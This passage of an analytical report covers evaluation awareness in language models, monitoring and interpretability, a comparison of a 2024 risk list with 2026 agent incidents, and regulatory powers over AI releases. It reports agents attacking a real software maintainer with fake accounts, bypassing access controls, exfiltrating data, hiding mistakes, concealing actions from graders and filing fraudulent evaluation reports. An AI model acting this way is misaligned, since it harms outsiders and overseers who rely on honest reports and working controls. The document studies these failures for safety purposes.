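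The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they knew they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

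Steel holds the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching. Tests of steel can still mislead, but engineers can correct this with a larger or more realistic sample. If an AI system behaves differently because it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will repeat the error.

Researchers who study people have long known that subjects may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this problem in psychology to the one in AI. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika compared the danger to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. Investigators exposed the cheating by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

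The equivalent for AI is to watch models in real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unknown kinds of failure in users' responses to a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation, with testing before release in a supporting role. Monitoring real use gives better evidence than a test the model recognises, but it can detect a failure only after the failure has happened where it has real consequences, which is too late if the loss allows no second attempt.

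Developers can also use interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Anthropic used them on transcripts of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gave little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

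### What analysts can study whatever the model does

Roel Dobbe, who brought Leveson's ideas to AI, argues that safety is a property of the whole system of technology, people and institutions, so examining a model alone cannot establish it. The 2026 incidents give this view considerable support, because people had made most of the decisions that turned a misbehaving model into a danger to outsiders.

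AISI deliberately ran its July test under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic traced four other incidents to a single partner that built test environments. The partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In Leveson's terms, Claude's process model was wrong because people had supplied false information and nobody had checked it. OpenAI lacked timely feedback. In October it published four cases from June, three of which it hadn't learned of until August or September.

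Analysts could have looked for each of these weaknesses without knowing how the models worked, for example by asking who would notice if a sandbox had an internet connection, and how soon. The repairs didn't require that knowledge either. Forlini reports that OpenAI blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, and AISI no longer provides internet access as standard. But these explanations were made in hindsight, and the evidence would be stronger if somebody had published these weaknesses before July.

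The idea of safeguards that fail together also carries over. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different techniques for making AI safe fail independently or share the same weaknesses. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a weakness that a model and its monitor could share. Mythos 5 often concluded, on bad grounds, that its real targets were simulated. In a separate incident at Anthropic, similar reasoning would probably have satisfied the company's monitor too by justifying the model's actions. A developer relying on both the model's own judgement and the monitor would therefore have had little more protection than one of them provides.

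Much of the imagined system also now exists. McLean and colleagues had to invent an AGI, its coworkers and its tasks. Analysts can now read transcripts of agents at work, interview the people who supervise them and measure how long an alarm takes to reach someone, a chance that researchers on free flight never had. This access may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

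### A 2024 list against the incidents of 2026

The Australian ergonomics group that imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI sorted the system's risks into five categories in 2024. As of 2026, there are enough real incidents to compare with the list.

AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. Shivam, in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that agents acted against real targets in 10 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code.

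OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own by mid-October. In one, an internal model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system and changed it. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* adds that the model kept its access even after the changes had been undone, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not report any of its actions to its graders.

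| Category in the 2024 study | Closest match in 2026 | Borne out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | A model invented earnings figures that it couldn't find | Yes |
| Goal alignment | Agents broke into systems, spent a stranger's money and attacked a software project to finish their tasks | Yes, most clearly |
| Super-intelligence | Some agents went unnoticed for months, but people could still stop them | No |
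| Over-control | No clear case | No |
| Enfeeblement | Reports of single incidents wouldn't reveal a gradual loss of skill | Untested |

The group's fears about goal alignment were fairly close to what happened. The agents of 2026 mostly pursued their goals at the expense of other values. In a reconstruction of the July attack, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 samples. When asked separately, it often acknowledged that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers think the model's most likely motive was to complete the task.

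But goal alignment is such a broad category that almost any disobedience would fit it. A more useful forecast would have described the mechanism, such as an agent convincing itself that its victims aren't real.

Some of what happened doesn't clearly fit any of the five categories. OpenAI's models exchanged requests across separate training runs by posting them in an internal software repository. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote instructions in their own working notes telling themselves to hide mistakes from the user. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. When agents cooperate, conceal things and corrupt the evidence, they undermine the feedback that every control depends on. Hendrycks and Mazeika had included deception in their 2022 list of possible hazards, so someone working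 from the older literature could have found it.

The study also concerned an imagined aircraft in service, while most of these incidents happened during training or testing. The victims included a volunteer programmer and a government website, and neither would appear in a diagram of the system under test.

This comparison illustrates the methods but does not validate them. Today's language-model agents differ greatly from an AGI flying a combat aircraft, and it is easy to fit cases into broad categories after the event. The companies also chose much of what to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, and warned against using its cases to estimate how often such incidents happen.

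### Who can refuse

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a commercial reactor, and a manufacturer needs FAA certification before airlines can fly a new type of airliner. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress made regulation independent by separating the two jobs.

Spaceflight and biology had weaker oversight. NASA judged the safety of its own Shuttle, and the recombinant DNA rules applied only to researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health.

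No American law requires a licence to train or release an advanced AI model, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the current arrangement a licensing system in practice. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

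The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, while most developers' public documents don't establish that anyone inside the company can. But it hasn't shown on what grounds it would do so, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. By contrast, both reactor companies and critics can read the rules those companies have to satisfy.

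Nuclear rules also put the burden of proof on the applicant, who must show that each new safety feature works. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would nearly reverse that burden. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). When a model may behave differently in tests than in use, both sides will struggle to prove their case, so the side with the burden of proof will often lose. Anthropic has said it will rewrite a different part of the bill, the one that would override some state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published a five-part proposal for legislation.

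Outside examiners work mostly by invitation. AISI tests models before release, but it is a research organisation within a British government department and issues no licences. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under a voluntary agreement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week pilot from November 2026 in which Transluce staff will work inside OpenAI and judge how well its internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can share their assessment with the company and the public, but they cannot hold back a model.
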